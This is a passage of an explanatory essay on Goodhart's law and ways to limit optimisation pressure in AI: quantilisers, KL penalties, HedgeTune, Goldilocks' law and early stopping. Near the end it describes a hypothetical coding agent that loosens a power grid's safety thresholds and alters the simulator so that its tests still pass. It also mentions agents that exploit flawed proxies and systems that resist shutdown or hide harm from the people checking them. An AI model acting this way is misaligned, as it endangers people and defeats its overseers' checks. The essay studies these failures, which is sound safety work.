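| 100% | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
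| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 2 | −1.00 |

The guarantee is best at 2%, which we can work out without knowing the true value of any single plan. The actual value may peak at a smaller share, because we assumed in the table that all the harmful plans score highly. Like the stopping rule, the quantiliser gives up some value to limit the damage.

The trusted distribution must actually be safe, though, and checking that crashes occur less than once in a million plans would take millions of examples. Harm must also be measured without subtracting unexpected benefits. If human plans do equal amounts of accidental harm and accidental good, their average net harm is zero, but the quantiliser might select only the harmful plans.

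Quantilisers are also poorly suited to tasks that humans can hardly do. If only one human plan in a million would succeed, *q* has to be about one in a million to find it reliably, and the bound on the expected cost is then a million times the human average.

### KL penalties and tuning on a sample

A KL penalty also keeps a system close to trusted behaviour, but it limits the average change, while a quantiliser limits how much each option's probability can rise. This matters when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, training made the most extreme answers ten trillion times as likely while adding only 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. A quantiliser that keeps the top 1% can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

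The penalised objective does not determine how strong the penalty should be. Developers can try several strengths and measure the results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that does this kind of search for methods that select among a model's outputs. HedgeTune uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which the average true score is highest.

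For best-of-*n*, the formula for the winner's rank *u* implies that the average true score peaks when true quality and ln *u* have zero covariance among the winners. A larger *n* will help if higher-ranked winners still tend to be better, but *n* is already too large if they tend to be worse.

HedgeTune also works for two softer kinds of selection. Soft best-of-*n* draws *n* candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to *e*^(λ × score). When λ is near zero, the scores have almost no effect, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-*n*. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates and keeps the best. When proxy scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A developer can therefore use it to imitate different penalty strengths without training a new model for each.

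HedgeTune relies on the paper's claim that there is at most one turning point, which doesn't hold in general. Suppose the correct answers make up 50% of the bottom 90% of the ranking, 80% of the next band up to the top 1%, 30% of the band from the top 1% to the top 0.01%, and all of the top 0.01%. The top-ranked answer is then correct 67% of the time with 16 candidates, 37% with 1,000 and almost always with 100,000. Accuracy rises, falls and rises again as candidates are added, so a search that assumes one turning point could stop at the wrong one.

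The sample also has to contain enough of the top-ranked answers. Best-of-1,000 usually picks from the top 0.1% of the ranking, and a random sample of 10,000 answers contains only about ten of those. HedgeTune is most useful when people can score a large sample once but can't score every answer the system will ever produce. It uses measurements of the target to find the peak, so it doesn't help when nobody can measure the target.

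### Goldilocks' law

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) bases Goldilocks' law on a model in which a designer uses a proxy reward to convey preferences between outcomes to an agent. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses a policy.

The paper argues that a policy chosen without any information is a safer starting point than a powerful agent with a poor objective. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays on the floor. A highly capable agent that maximises a randomly chosen reward may rearrange the world to suit that reward, which is likely to be catastrophic.

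The constrained agent starts from a mix of the best uninformed policies and maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(chosen mix ‖ starting mix)

The paper interprets λ as optimisation pressure, though λ is a setting that works like the reciprocal of a penalty strength. When λ is zero, the agent keeps the starting mix, and as λ grows, the agent approaches a pure maximiser.

In an invented example, half the starting policies are good, with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. Almost all the rest are poor, with a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. One in a million is catastrophic, with a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 3.

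| λ | Chance of a good policy | Chance of a catastrophic policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.001% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.08% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 95% | 4% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | −1.00 |

A moderate λ beats both extremes because raising λ favours good policies over poor ones before it makes the catastrophic one common. For very small λ, true value rises by about λ times the covariance between proxy and true value across the starting policies. So even a crude proxy helps at first if this covariance is positive.

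The law requires only some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out. It guarantees that a helpful proxy exists, but not that a developer's existing proxy is one. Finding the right λ is also difficult. In the example, if the catastrophic policy were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the average at λ = 5 would be 0.60 instead of 0.53. Without knowing how rare catastrophic policies were, a designer couldn't tell whether 5 was too high.

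### Does an unknown breaking point call for a limit?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI must limit optimisation because we can't locate the breaking point in advance. It identifies two sources of mismatch. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are limited. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. According to the paper, nobody can compare the tails of the target and the mismatch, or find the breaking point, because nobody can write the target down mathematically.

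It adds that a capable system with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off (instrumental convergence), so passing the breaking point could lead to an irreversible loss of control. The paper recommends limiting optimisation by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or by restricting the model's capacity.

The premise about measurement is too strong. People can't write a formula for a good essay, but they can grade a sample of essays and so learn something about how far a reward model's scores are from their own judgements. The paper is more convincing about extreme errors, because an ordinary sample will rarely contain them.

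The case for a limit depends mainly on how large and how reversible the loss from too much optimisation would be. Not knowing the breaking point isn't enough to justify a limit, because the breaking point may not exist or may be so far away that stopping now would waste most of the benefit. Suppose another round of training gains 1 point if the peak is still ahead and loses 1 point if it has passed. Training is then worthwhile if the chance that the peak has passed is below one-half. If the loss would be 100 points, that chance has to be below 1 in 101. For general-purpose AI, the paper's case for an irreversible loss depends on instrumental convergence, and the paper notes that some researchers dispute how inevitable this is.

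The argument also doesn't establish where the limit should be. If the breaking point is unknown, no one can measure a safety margin from it, and any particular limit could be far too strict or already past that point. A quantiliser avoids this difficulty by setting its limit relative to trusted behaviour, but someone then has to know how much harm that behaviour does.

A developer who can't predict the breaking point can still check whether the system has passed it, by pausing at intervals to have people judge a sample. If quality has fallen, the developer can return to an earlier version. This is reasonable when the harm is visible and reversible, such as worse summaries, but much less reassuring when the harm is rare, permanent, or something a capable system could hide from the people checking.

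### Why limits are hard to keep

A limit on one step doesn't necessarily limit the total. Suppose a developer caps best-of-*n* at 16 candidates, but a user requests ten answers and keeps the one the same reward model scores highest. The user has in effect selected from 160 candidates. Repeated quantilising compounds in the same way. Keeping the top 10% twice amounts to keeping the top 1%, and the bound on expected harm rises from 10 to 100 times the average under the trusted distribution.

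The peak can also move. *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that a deployed system may change the world it learns from, as when recommendations alter what users watch. A limit that was right last year may therefore be wrong now. Competition can also make a limit harder to keep to, because a company that stops early may lose customers to a rival whose score keeps rising.

### Improving the proxy instead

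Limiting optimisation pressure doesn't fix the proxy's flaws. If Hanoi had paid for only 200 rat tails a day, residents might still have farmed rats to supply them. Paying only for inspected kills would have removed the reason to farm rats.

Instead of stopping at the fence, the walker could likewise ask whether east or west is better, and either answer would lead to a higher true reward. If west is better, following the fence 10 km west raises the true reward from 8 to 15.6. If east is better, the walker can turn round and follow the fence 10 km east, which loses 2 km of northward progress but still raises the true reward to 12.4.

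Karwowski and colleagues describe a training method based on this idea. When the stopping rule would end training, the algorithm gets more information about the true reward, updates the proxy, and continues with a smaller θ. They prove that this method eventually reaches the best policy if the updated proxies become arbitrarily accurate. This condition is hard to meet, but the method shows when new information is most needed, so people don't have to check every step.

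*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proposes continually updating the proxy, because constraining an agent limits the good it can do as well as the harm. The designer could give feedback as the agent acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from the environment what the designer wants. The paper's warnings about catastrophe apply only to a proxy fixed in advance, so it leaves open whether updating would be enough.

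Repairing a proxy's flaws one at a time may not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and success in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could prohibit both changes after discovering them, but couldn't list every other failure in advance. The designer also has to make each repair before the damage is done, which is hardest with a fast and capable system.

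Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, has suggested borrowing remedies for overfitting, in which performance on the training data is the proxy and performance on new data is the target. His list includes both better proxies and limits on pressure. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Remedy | Against overfitting | Against other proxy failures |
|---|---|---|
| Align the proxy better | Collect data closer to real use | Pay only for rats killed in the sewers |
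| Add a penalty | Penalise large weights | Penalise distance from trusted behaviour |
| Add noise | Disturb the model at random during training | Choose test tasks at random |
| Stop early | Stop when results on separate data get worse | Stop when sampled quality falls |
| Restrict capacity | Use a smaller model | Give an agent fewer tools |
| Increase capacity | Use a much larger model | Use an agent able to do the task honestly |

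The last two remedies conflict. Very large neural networks sometimes overfit less than medium-sized ones, so more capacity can help. But some of Pan's larger agents did worse on the target because they found better ways to exploit the proxy, so adding capacity may not help when the reward is flawed.

Early stopping works well against overfitting because developers can set aside some data and measure performance on it directly. For other proxies, the equivalent is a sample of the target that the optimiser doesn't use, such as human judgements kept out of training. If developers use that sample to choose between many versions of a system, they start to optimise for it too, as entrants did with Kaggle's public leaderboard, and eventually need a new sample.
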